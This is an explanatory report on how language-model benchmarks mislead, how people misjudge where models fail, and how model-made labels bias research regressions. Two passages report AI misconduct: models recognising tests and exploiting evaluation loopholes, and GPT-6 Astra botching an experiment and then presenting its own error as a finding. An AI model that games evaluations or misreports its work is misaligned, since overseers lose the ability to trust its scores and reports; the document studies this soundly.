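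Ludwig and colleagues describe an experiment in which leakage of later events is easier to see. Sarkar and Vafa asked Llama 2 to predict the risks companies faced, using the companies' conference calls from September to November 2019. In more than a quarter of cases, the model mentioned Covid-19, which nobody on those calls could have known about.

#### When overlap biases a score

Overlap does not always make a score wrong, because that depends on what the score is supposed to estimate. In the framework of Ludwig and colleagues, the bias for each text depends on the quantity

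$$\frac{P(t_r \mid \text{text } r \text{ is in the researcher's sample})}{P(t_r)} - 1$$

where $t_r$ records whether the text was in the model's training data. The quantity is zero when knowing that the researcher picked a text tells us nothing about whether the model trained on it. When it isn't zero, the score is biased if the model also does better (or worse) on the texts it has seen.

If a researcher wants to predict how often economics papers from 2000 to 2020 get cited, and tests the model on a random sample of those papers, the quantity is zero because the sampling doesn't depend on which papers the model has seen. Her result is a fair estimate of the model's performance on that archive, including the papers it has memorised. In the earlier example, 80% would be correct for the archive but not for next year's papers, which are closer to what most people who read a benchmark score care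 about.

The safest design uses a model with public, fixed weights and tests it only on documents published after the weights were released. Confidential documents, such as a court's case notes, also work if they have never been public. Closed models are harder to test because their developers don't disclose the training data and may keep training them. Testing can also cause leakage. Ludwig and colleagues cite an estimate that users may have passed 263 benchmarks to OpenAI through its chat interface and API.

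A new version of an old test can give some idea of how much a model's score depends on prior knowledge. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test of GPT-6 Astra on the strategy video game *Slay the Spire*, which is nearly a decade old and much discussed online, and on a sequel released this year. At the highest difficulty, the model won 17% of its games in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel is easier at that setting (top players win an estimated 95% of games, compared with 85% in the original), so the higher win rate does not mean that the model was better at the new game. But the increase would be hard to explain if the model had relied mainly on what people had written about the original.

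### Whether the test measures what its name promises

A benchmark that no model has seen can still mislead if it measures something other than what its name suggests. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks for language models, uses the term *construct validity* for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers build tests for constructs, which are things they can't observe directly, such as personality. "Reasoning" and "mathematical ability" are also constructs.

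A benchmark can do well on some checks of construct validity and badly on others. GSM8K, the set of school word problems, has *face validity* as a test of mathematical reasoning because its problems look like ones that take reasoning to solve. It has little *content validity*, which requires covering all the important parts of mathematical reasoning, because it has no proofs and little beyond arithmetic. The other checks are whether scores correlate with scores on other tests of mathematics (*convergent validity*), correlate less with scores on tests of different abilities (*discriminant validity*), and correlate with some outcome outside the test, such as success at engineering calculations (*criterion validity*).

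*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats convergent and discriminant validity as the core of construct validity as psychologists first set it out in 1955. Convergent validity is easy to find among language models, since a model that does well on one mathematics test usually does well on others. Discriminant validity is harder to find, because models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at nearly everything else. If a mathematics benchmark correlates at 0.9 with both another mathematics benchmark and a reading test, a high score on it is good evidence that the model is capable in general, but much weaker evidence of a distinct ability to reason mathematically.

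Criterion validity matters most to people who want to use a model for a particular job, but claims about it often rest on an assumption carried over from testing people. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* gives the well-known example of the US medical licensing exam. High scores led many people to infer that language models could reason clinically as well as doctors, although the exam consists of multiple-choice questions designed to test large numbers of candidates. Other researchers then gave models difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which are closer to clinical practice, and leading models did well on those too. The exam scores were weak evidence for the conclusion, but the diagnostic cases gave it better support.

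Some benchmarks also have more obvious faults. According to Mantell and Stewart, Epoch AI published verdicts on four benchmarks in October 2026, rating one as verified and three as flawed. It had too little information to judge four others. The sample is small, and Epoch AI may have looked first at benchmarks it had doubts about, so the proportion of flawed benchmarks may not hold more widely.

A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A score then partly measures how the model acts when it recognises a test. They raise this mainly as a problem for safety testing, where a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. It is less clear that recognising a test distorts an arithmetic score, although a model can raise its score on any subject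 by exploiting a loophole in the marking.

### Tidy questions and real work

Benchmark questions usually contain everything needed to answer them, and their answers are easy to mark. Office tasks often lack both of these properties, and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) suggests that this is one reason why AI's economic effects have lagged behind its scores. Two other reasons it gives are that designers calibrate many benchmarks to separate new models from old ones, not to compare models with people, and that developers sometimes train their models for the test.

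To test models on something closer to real work, Epoch AI gave six of them 11 tasks of the kind its own staff do. The tasks included designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, studying AI data centres, and planning research. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. Each had one attempt at each task, without help. Graders judged the work with the checklist they would use for a colleague's.

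The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues point out that these may have been the easy requirements, so the score does not mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job. Every piece of work would have been sent back for revision or rejected. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A person checking only whether the report had a method, results and a conclusion might well have passed it.

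The test is closer to real work than most, but no model met the standard partly because of how Epoch AI chose the tasks. The researchers had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If researchers remove tasks once a model can do them, models will always fail the ones that remain. The result is good evidence that models still can't do some of Epoch AI's work, but it is a poor measure of how much.

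A second round in November tested newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that again none of six models met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Those two had roughly equal scores on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the requirements, 17 percentage points fewer than Claude Fable 5.2. In October, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had been level on the work tasks, although Mantell and Stewart put GPT-6 Astra three points ahead on the index.

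Seventeen points is a large gap, but a small set of tasks can't measure it precisely. If the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference over 11 tasks, as in October, has a standard error of about 7.5 points. A measured gap of 17 would then be unlikely to arise by chance, but the true gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 32 points. The tasks also reflect one organisation's tastes, and a company with different work might find the two models closer together or in the opposite order.

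Benchmarks can include some of the mess of real work. Artificial Analysis built one around projects that would take several weeks, with the information scattered over thousands of files such as emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and data exports. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half the criteria. On the business cases, where the prompt contained the whole case, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 met every criterion on about half the questions. The checklists are different, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but having to find the relevant facts probably explains much of the difference.

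### The common factor in scores

The best argument that benchmarks are still useful is that models that do well on one tend to do well on others, even in subjects that seem unrelated. This is why Epoch AI can reduce many scores to one index. Ruan and colleagues used the same regularity in their work on *observational scaling laws* (2024). They summarised the benchmark scores of existing models in a few numbers, and used these to predict how models would do on more complex tests.

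The simplest description of this pattern is what statisticians call a *latent factor model*, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* also takes as its starting point. With scores measured from each benchmark's average, it can be written

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j\,\theta_i + u_{ij}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$, $\theta_i$ is the model's general ability, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the benchmark depends on that ability, and $u_{ij}$ is whatever is left over. The remainder includes chance, but also anything specific to that model on that benchmark, such as a gap in its training data. When the remainders are small, $\theta_i$ accounts for most of the differences between models.

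Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two explanations for the common factor. One is that a general capability, rather like IQ in people, underlies the scores. The other is that companies try to improve every new model in many subjects at once, for example by obtaining training data for each one. Scores would then rise together even if progress in one subject didn't help with the others.

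Which explanation is right matters a lot for unusual tasks. If a general capability drives the scores, a model with a high index should also be better at a job no developer has thought about, such as sorting a historian's collection of letters by theme. But if companies improve their models one subject at a time, the index may not predict performance on that job at all.

There is some evidence for a general capability. Models have improved on a set of puzzles that Epoch AI drew from an undisclosed game, and developers seem unlikely to have trained them for it. On MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models write large programs from scratch, they do nearly as well in rarely used programming languages as in common ones. Epoch AI is less sure that the capability extends to tasks further from the training data, especially those whose results are hard to check. The results in both of Epoch AI's examples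 are fairly easy to check, and in its own office, models did worst on open-ended work. Both explanations are probably true to some extent.

Large differences on the index seem to carry over to real work. In the October test, leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with those. Scores also track progress over time. On the business cases, OpenAI's models improved by about 23 percentage points in two years, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4, and the gain extended beyond calculation.

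#### Choosing a model and knowing its error rate

A strong common factor is therefore a real help in choosing a model, provided the candidates are far enough apart. Suppose scores on a user's task have a correlation of 0.9 with a general index, and that they vary between models with a standard deviation of 15 points. The part of a score that the index does not explain then has a standard deviation of

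$$15 \times \sqrt{1-0.9^2} \approx 6.5 \text{ points}$$

If one model is two standard deviations above another on the index, it should score about 27 points higher on the task, and it will do better more than 99% of the time (assuming that the unexplained parts are independent and normally distributed). If it is only a tenth of a standard deviation ahead, it will do better only about 56% of the time. Among pairs of models with the same index score, about one in 15 would differ by 17 points or more on the task. The gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore compatible with a strong common factor.

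Most buyers choose among the few top models, whose scores on the index differ least. When two models have similar scores, even the layout of a prompt can change which one scores higher.

A correlation between benchmark scores and scores on a user's task does not show how often the chosen model will be wrong, because it does not depend on the level of the scores. Suppose three models score 70%, 80% and 90% on a benchmark, and 15%, 25% and 35% on the task. The correlation is perfect and the benchmark identifies the best model, but that model still gets 65% of the task wrong. The user could not have predicted this from the benchmark scores, since the correlation would be the same if the models had scored 75%, 85% and 95% on the task.

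We cannot infer the missing level from the common factor, because all the models may share a weakness. If little text exists about a subject, every developer will have little to train on. All the models will then do badly on that subject, though the stronger ones may still do better than the weaker ones. For a researcher who wants a model to label texts, a shared weakness is worse than a difference between models, because comparing the models' answers may not reveal it.

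#### Predicting success on a single question

A more detailed approach replaces the single score with a profile of the model's abilities. *General Scales* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) rates each question by how much it demands of abilities such as logical reasoning or specialised knowledge, then uses a model's results to estimate how its success rate falls as each demand rises. A statistical model can combine the question's ratings with these estimates to predict whether the language model will answer a particular question correctly, even if the question comes from a benchmark not used in the fitting. Zhou and colleagues found that these predictions were better than predictions made directly from the question's text, especially on new kinds of task.

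A simplified version with a single scale shows the advantage over an average. Let the chance of success be

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(\theta-d)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's level on the scale, $d$ is the level the question demands, and $s$ controls how sharply success falls off. With $\theta = 4$ and $s = 2$, a question that demands level 3 has an 88% chance of a correct answer, and one that demands level 5 has a 12% chance. If half of a benchmark's questions are of each kind, the model will score 50%, a figure that describes neither. A user whose questions all demand level 5 can see from the profile that the model is unsuitable.

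The method can only predict failures that its scales describe. In the example of the ten skills, it would catch the problem if one of the scales measured what the tenth skill requires, but not otherwise. Some known causes of error also have nothing to do with how demanding a question is. For example, a misplaced line break can change a model's answer without making the question harder by any sensible scale. And if the method predicts an 88% chance of success on each of 1,000 texts, the user can expect about 120 errors but won't know which texts the model will get wrong or whether they have something in common. To find out, the user has to check some of the model's answers on those texts.

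## How people misjudge where a model will fail

People usually decide whether to give a model a task after seeing a few of its answers, and they generalise from those answers much as they would from a colleague's. Someone who has passed a chemistry exam can almost certainly do other chemistry of the same kind, because people who master the hard parts of a subject have nearly always learned the easy parts first. A model that passes the same exam may not be able to, because a model can define a concept correctly and still fail to apply it.

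### Generalising from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this kind of inference the *human generalisation function*. It takes one question and the model's answer, and returns a person's belief that the model will get some other question right. If people use a model only where they expect it to succeed, its accuracy in use is

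$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\,t(x, f(x))$$

where $f$ is the model, $t$ is 1 if its answer to question $x$ is correct and 0 if not, and $h(x \mid f)$ is the share of its work that consists of question $x$. On a benchmark this share is fixed in advance. In use it depends on what people believe about the model, and so a better model can end up with a worse record.

Suppose one model can do arithmetic and nothing else. A second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user who sees the first model fail at calculus gives it only arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. A user who sees the second succeed at multivariable calculus may trust it with all three subjects. If the user asks about each equally often, a third of the second model's answers are wrong, even though it is at least as good as the first on every question.

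The researchers used an online survey to measure how people generalise. Respondents estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how an unnamed model had answered a different question, then revised their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 tasks in two benchmarks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, respondents didn't change their estimates, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs for which they would, and mostly used those. The survey is therefore not a fair measure of how often people generalise.

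The data show that people generalise in regular ways. Given two new pairs of questions, one that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT identified which was which about 81% of the time. A rule based only on whether the first answer was correct was right 60% of the time. BERT's predictions also suggest that people give more weight to failures than to successes. The predicted chance of a revised belief was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

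The researchers then compared these beliefs with the actual performance of eight models, using the score

$$\ell_\alpha = y\,b + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

where $b$ is the belief that the model will be right, $y$ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $\alpha$ is the weight on wrong answers. They rescaled the average to lie between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 1$, GPT-4 had the best score (0.569). With $\alpha = 99$, meant to represent a user who needs to be 99% sure, it had the worst, at 0.379 against 0.392 for Alpaca, a far weaker model. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can inspire false confidence where mistakes are costly.

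The calculus example proves that a better model can do worse in use, but the survey is weak evidence that GPT-4 did. With $\alpha = 99$, the score depends almost entirely on the wrong answers, so it is roughly the average doubt about questions the model gets wrong. The estimated belief on those questions was just over 60% for all eight models, and GPT-4 differed from Alpaca by little more than one point. If GPT-4 got 150 of the 500 sampled questions wrong, and beliefs had a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of its score alone would be about 1.2 points. Someone who needed 99% certainty would also not use a model they thought had a 60% chance of being right. The beliefs in this comparison were also BERT's predictions, not people's answers.

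### Easy for people, easy for AI?

One reason for the mistaken generalisations may be that people judge a task's difficulty for AI by its difficulty for themselves. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this *human projection* and write it as

$$\tilde\delta_A = \lambda\,\delta_H + (1-\lambda)\,\delta_A$$

where $\delta_H$ is how hard a task is for people, $\delta_A$ how hard it is for the AI, and $\tilde\delta_A$ how hard people think it is for the AI. At $\lambda = 0$ they judge the AI on its own terms, and at $\lambda = 1$ they treat it as a person.

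The first experiment used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, and defined difficulty as the percentage of people who got a problem wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% of the problems right, and was about as accurate on problems people found hard as on those they found easy. But the 911 participants who predicted its answers expected its accuracy to fall from about 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest. Their expectations fell by 0.32 points for each extra percentage point of difficulty. Another 222 participants, who predicted the answers of a random person, lowered their expectations by about twice as much.

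Projection also affects what people learn from a single result. When ChatGPT solved a hard problem, people's expectations of it rose more than when it solved an easy one, with a difference of about 13 points over the range of difficulty tested. When it failed an easy problem, their expectations fell about five points more than when it failed a hard one. Both reactions would make sense for a student, but ChatGPT failed easy and hard problems about equally often.

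#### Trust after an odd mistake

The second setting was a real chatbot that answers parents' questions by matching them to a library of answers checked by people. When it misunderstands, it gives a good answer to the wrong question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, it might explain where to install one or discuss brands of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

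Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful chatbot answers followed by two useless ones. For half the parents, the useless answers were understandable misreadings of the question. For the other half, they were odd mistakes. Other parents had rated the two kinds equally useless. Trust fell in both groups, but it fell 75% more after the odd mistakes. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a list of articles, 49% chose the chatbot after understandable mistakes and 39% after odd ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used the chatbot, which is only about 15 people and 6 people.

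The experiment shows that the oddness of a mistake matters to people, but it is less clear that they were wrong to care. Although the chatbot is accurate overall, participants had seen only five answers, and an answer about baby food could well be a sign of a cruder matching system. We would need to know how often odd mistakes come from bad chatbots to show that participants overreacted.

A later experiment found much less aversion to failures on easy tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it worked. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and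 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers suggest that it matters both whether the frontier matches what a user expected and how clearly the user can see it. Their participants saw the tasks in rough order of difficulty, which made the pattern easy to spot, whereas two isolated answers about baby food show no pattern. This explanation would reconcile the two results, but no experiment has yet varied only the clarity of the pattern.

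### Pockets and holes

Even a user who never projects human difficulty onto a model can be unable to tell where it is reliable. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* describes that situation mathematically. Tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer is a number that wanders randomly along the line (a Brownian motion), so that answers to neighbouring tasks are usually close and distant ones can differ a lot. The AI knows the right answer at scattered points and fills each gap by drawing a straight line between the known answers at its two ends. For a task $x$ in a gap between known points $a$ and $b$, its expected squared error is

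$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{(x-a)(b-x)}{b-a}$$

The error is zero at the known points and largest midway between them. It reaches 2 in a gap of length 8 but only 0.5 in a gap of length 2. The AI therefore does well where there are many known points and poorly in long gaps. The user may know from benchmarks or anecdotes how good the AI is overall, but can't see where the known points are.

Gans gives the example of a bridge with equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the *inspection paradox*. If the known points fall at random with density $\lambda$ (a Poisson process), the average gap is $1/\lambda$, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages $2/\lambda$. A test with one question from each gap would find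 only half the error that users meet. Gans suspects that many benchmarks come close to this by covering well-documented subjects too heavily, but he assumes the effect and doesn't measure it. A benchmark with questions drawn from real use would avoid the problem.

The main result concerns a user who must rely on the AI for every task or for none. Using it on task $x$ is worth $1 - \sigma^2(x)/q$, where $q$ is the largest error at which it is still worth using, and not using it is worth zero. The average error is $1/(3\lambda)$, so this user should adopt the AI only if

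$$R = 3\lambda q \ge 1$$

A user who could see the error in advance would do better by using the AI only where $\sigma^2(x)$ is below $q$. The table gives the average value per task for both users, calculated from Gans's formulas. A perfect AI would be worth 1 per task.

| $R$ | User who can't see the holes | User who can |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

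At $R = 1$, the AI is worthless to the first user, while the second relies on it for about 62% of tasks and gets a third of the value that a perfect AI would provide. Knowing where the AI fails is most useful around this point, and almost useless once the AI is very reliable for the purpose. Since $q$ is small when mistakes have serious consequences, the same AI can have $R = 4$ for drafting emails and $R = 0.5$ for legal advice.

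In the model, a better AI may also bring no visible benefit. Doubling the density of known points from $R = 0.5$ to $R = 1$ halves the average error, but the first user still has no reason to adopt. Gaps tend to shrink, but the long ones stay just as long relative to the average, so failures remain surprising. This assumes that new points are added at random. A developer who looks for the longest gaps can do better, because a new point in the middle of a gap reduces total error in proportion to the square of the gap's length.

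In this account, experience moves a user from the first column towards the second. Gans argues that the move is slow when there are many kinds of task, or when reliability changes sharply between similar ones. Gans's model is useful for reasoning about jaggedness, but it can't be used to measure how large the holes are in any actual system. It also values the AI by its average squared error, so it may understate the harm from a rare disaster.

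### Whether practice helps

People learn how good an AI is at a single kind of task. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw an AI's stated confidence and then learned whether the AI had been right. Over 50 trials, they became substantially better at judging when to believe the AI, even when its stated confidence was misleading. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people relied more on a language model that had been consistently helpful than on one with a mixed record. They did not distinguish between human advisers in this way, perhaps because the advisers often knew little about the positions they had to defend.

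People learn where a system fails more slowly when it does several jobs. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people ten trials each of grammar checking, trip planning and questions about pictures. The simulated assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trip planning and 90% on pictures. Participants saw the correct answer after every trial and changed their beliefs about the assistant in the right direction, but only about half as much as probability theory prescribes. For example, someone who believes the assistant is right 80% of the time, as firmly as if they had seen it get eight of ten answers right, should lower that estimate to 8/11, or 73%, after one mistake. The typical participant would lower it only to about 76%.

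Participants also carried beliefs over from one task to the next. Each extra 10 points of confidence at the end of one task added about three points at the start of another. Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so some carry-over is reasonable at first. It becomes a problem when people are slow to correct it.

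The best evidence on learning a boundary comes from another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux. Participants assigned 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either a random person or an AI, and saw whether their choice answered correctly. People got 78% of the blue problems right but only 23% of the green ones, while the AI got 66% of each right. The best policy was therefore to use people for blue problems and the AI for green ones.

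After the 60 trials, 55% of participants chose the best policy when the AI had a name and a humanlike presentation, and 73% did when it was presented as a black box. The shares who gave the AI every problem were 34% and 15%, respectively. So most people found the boundary, and presenting the AI less like a person seems to have helped. But each group had fewer than 60 people, and in an earlier, larger sample the black-box presentation reduced overuse without making the best choice more common. Overuse also made only a small difference to the results. Over 20 problems, the best policy yields 14.4 correct answers on average, and giving the AI everything yields 13.2.

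Outside the laboratory, tasks don't come in two colours, and users often don't find out whether an answer was right. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that people often see results only for the choices they made, so more use will not by itself correct a false belief. Models also change faster than people's beliefs about them. Someone who had good reason to stop giving a model a certain job in 2024 has since seen no results that would show whether a newer model can do it.

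## What goes wrong when model labels enter a research study

A researcher who wants to know whether Democrats sponsor more health bills than Republicans first needs the topic of every bill. Reading 10,000 descriptions takes weeks, so she might ask a language model to label each one. She then puts the labels, most of which nobody reads, into a regression, which estimates how one quantity changes with another. She publishes a coefficient calculated from all the labels, and that coefficient can be wrong even when the labels look good.

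*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers on using language models to label social science data. Eighty-five recommended the practice, at least under some conditions, and 48 of those 85 did not address validating the model.

### How errors in labels bias a coefficient

The framework of Ludwig and colleagues, revised in December 2025, starts from the measurement a researcher would trust if she had unlimited time, usually her own careful reading. Call the label it would give $V$. The model's label is $\hat V$, and its error is $\Delta = \hat V - V$. The covariate $W$ is whatever she wants to relate the labels to, such as the sponsor's party. With one covariate, the coefficient from the true labels is the covariance of $W$ and $V$ divided by the variance of $W$. The plug-in estimate uses $\hat V$ instead. Since $\hat V = V + \Delta$, it splits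 into two parts:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(W,\hat V)}{\operatorname{Var}(W)} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(W,V)}{\operatorname{Var}(W)} + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(W,\Delta)}{\operatorname{Var}(W)}$$

The first part is the correct coefficient. The second is the coefficient from regressing the error on $W$, and it equals the entire bias. If the errors are unrelated to $W$, the plug-in estimate is right on average, no matter how many errors there are.

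Suppose a researcher uses a model to compare two groups of 5,000 texts, and 30% of the texts in each group are actually positive. In the first group, the model wrongly labels 8% of all texts positive and 2% negative. In the second, it wrongly labels 2% positive and 4% negative. The model therefore labels 30 + 8 − 2 = 36% of the first group positive and 30 + 2 − 4 = 28% of the second. Its labels are 92% accurate overall, but they produce a gap of eight percentage points between groups whose true shares are equal.

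The standard error of this eight-point gap is about 0.9 points, so the result looks conclusive. More data would not remove the gap, because the model would make the same kinds of mistakes in every sample. With 50,000 texts in each group, the false gap would still be eight points, but its standard error would fall to 0.3 points.

Accuracy does limit the false gap. With two groups of equal size, the gap can't exceed the sum of their error rates, which is 16 points in this example. But to guarantee a false gap of less than one point, the labels would have to be more than 99.5% accurate. If one group made up only a tenth of the texts, the labels would have to be more than 99.9% accurate, because all the errors could fall in that group.

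No level of accuracy short of perfection is safe for every study, because some comparison will always be correlated with the errors. If a model mislabels only sarcastic texts, a study comparing sarcastic texts with sincere ones will have all its errors in the sarcastic group. Ludwig and colleagues prove more generally that a researcher who knows only that a model's errors are small can't rule out that they bias her estimate. This standard is strict, since it covers every possible regression and she may be running only one. She could safely use imperfect labels if she knew that their errors were unrelated to her own covariate, but a benchmark score doesn't measure that relationship.

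Labeling errors can correlate with a covariate for ordinary reasons. Ferrara (2026), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Using Large Language Models and Generative AI*, gives the example of searching for reports of lynchings in old American newspapers, which rarely used the word "lynching" for mob killings before the 1880s. A model that relied on the modern term would miss more of the early cases, so a regression on year would show a rise partly caused by the change in vocabulary. Models also tend to read English better than other languages, so comparisons between countries can have the same problem.

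Even random errors in yes-or-no labels can bias a comparison between two groups. If a model has a 15% chance of flipping each label, both groups' rates move towards 50%, and a true gap of 20 percentage points shrinks to 14. A true gap of zero stays at zero, so this kind of error makes real effects harder to detect without creating false ones.

#### Labels as the explanatory variable

The bias has a different form when the label explains something else, for example when a researcher asks whether good news raises a company's share price. Now $W$ is the outcome. If $\alpha$ is the coefficient that the true labels would give, the plug-in estimate is

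$$\alpha_{\text{plug-in}} = \lambda\,\alpha + \kappa$$

where $\lambda$ is the coefficient from regressing the true label on the model's label, and $\kappa$ is the coefficient from regressing the part of $W$ that the true label leaves unexplained on the model's label.

Suppose 30% of headlines are good news and the model flips 10% of its labels at random. Of the headlines it labels as good news, 79% really are, compared with 5% of the others, so $\lambda$ is about 0.75. If good news raises returns by one percentage point, the regression will show about three-quarters of a point.

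The term $\kappa$ is zero when the errors are random, but it can be nonzero when they are not. A model whose training data covered the period after an ambiguous headline might label the headline as good news because it has learned that the shares went up. This training leakage would make headlines look better at predicting returns than they are.

### Headlines and bills

Ludwig and colleagues tested how much the choice of model and prompt matters in two regressions that an economist might run. The first used financial news headlines from 2019. Five OpenAI models labelled each headline as good, bad or neutral news for the company, with nine prompts per model. The oldest model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the others were GPT-4o, its smaller version GPT-4o mini, and two small versions of GPT-5, called mini and nano. The prompts asked for different output formats, gave the model a persona such as an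 expert in finance, or told it to think carefully or step by step.

The researchers ran separate regressions for each combination of model and prompt, using the labels to predict the company's share returns over the next one, five and ten days. The table shows how the estimated coefficients varied across the combinations. For comparison, the average return was 0.05 over one day and 0.59 over ten days.

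| Label | Days after headline | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 | −2.48 | −0.22 | 0.08 |
| Positive | 5 | −1.79 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Positive | 10 | −1.58 | 0.64 | 1.19 |
| Negative | 1 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 3.47 |
| Negative | 5 | −0.20 | 1.08 | 2.33 |
| Negative | 10 | −0.13 | 1.16 | 2.51 |

The ranges are wide, and five of the six include zero. The medians are also strange because, taken at face value, they would mean that shares tend to do better after bad news than after neutral news.

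The design of the regression probably explains some of this. Each model also rated how large the news was, and the regression interacts the label with that rating. The coefficient on "positive" therefore applies to a positive headline with a rated magnitude of zero. If a model rarely gives that rating, the coefficient is an extrapolation, and it can change a lot when another model uses the scale slightly differently. A regression on the labels alone would show how much of the spread comes from the labels. The estimates can't all be right, but these headlines have no human labels, so the results don't show which estimates are wrong.

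The second application is easier to interpret. Four of the models (all except GPT-4o mini) labelled 10,000 bills from the US Congress by policy topic, again with various prompts. The researchers regressed each topic on three facts about the bill. The table gives the median estimate in percentage points, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets. The ideology score comes from the sponsor's voting record, and its column shows the effect of a one-unit increase.

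| Topic | Sponsor's ideology score | Sponsor is a Democrat | Bill began in the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | −2.0 (−2.3 to −0.6) | 1.4 (0.3 to 1.6) | 0.4 (0.1 to 1.2) |
| Banking and commerce | 1.3 (0.7 to 2.2) | −1.0 (−1.5 to −0.4) | −0.9 (−1.6 to −0.1) |
| Defence | 2.2 (1.5 to 3.4) | −0.4 (−0.9 to 0.0) | −0.6 (−1.9 to −0.3) |
| Government operations | 1.5 (0.0 to 2.8) | −0.4 (−1.4 to 0.3) | −1.3 (−2.0 to −0.6) |
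| Public lands and water | 2.7 (2.0 to 3.0) | −0.7 (−1.0 to −0.3) | 3.2 (2.5 to 3.6) |

Most of these estimates keep the same sign across models and prompts. Twelve of the 15 ranges lie entirely on one side of zero, two reach zero after rounding, and one crosses it. The sizes are less stable. For example, the estimated effect of Democratic sponsorship on the chance that a bill is about health varies from 0.3 to 1.6 points. Researchers who only wanted to know which party sponsors more health bills would probably have reached the same answer with any of the models, but those who needed the size of the difference would not.

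Trained annotators had already labelled these bills by hand, so Ludwig and colleagues could also check the model-based estimates against those from the human labels. They repeatedly drew random samples of 5,000 bills and calculated a 95% confidence interval from the model's labels each time. With GPT-4o, the interval contained the coefficient from the human labels 92% of the time in the median regression, close to the intended 95%, but 64% of the time or less in the worst twentieth of regressions. GPT-5 nano, a newer but smaller model, did worse, at 78% in the median regression and 39% or less in the worst twentieth. A researcher with only the model's labels could not have told which regressions had failed badly.

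Agreement between several models is not a safe check on their labels, because the models can share a weakness. For the same reason, Ludwig and colleagues reject using the labels from one prompt to correct those from another, a standard remedy for measurement error. The remedy requires the two sets of errors to be independent, and errors from two prompts to the same model almost certainly are not.

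### Two published studies, labelled again

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, show that a less accurate labeller can distort a study's estimate less than a more accurate one. They simulated a drug trial in which labels recorded whether each patient's notes mentioned a side effect. The drug's true effect was 1.0 (in log-odds). A labeller with 85% accuracy that made random mistakes gave an estimate of 0.62. A labeller with 93.6% accuracy that missed side effects mostly among treated patients gave 0.37, and one with 93.8% accuracy that missed them mostly among untreated patients gave 1.43.

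They then replaced the human labels in two published studies with labels from eight open-weight models. One was a randomised trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 young pupils in the United States. The programme's effect on social studies writing was 0.44 when humans graded the essays and between 0.19 and 0.35 when the models graded them. All the effects based on the models' scores were statistically significant.

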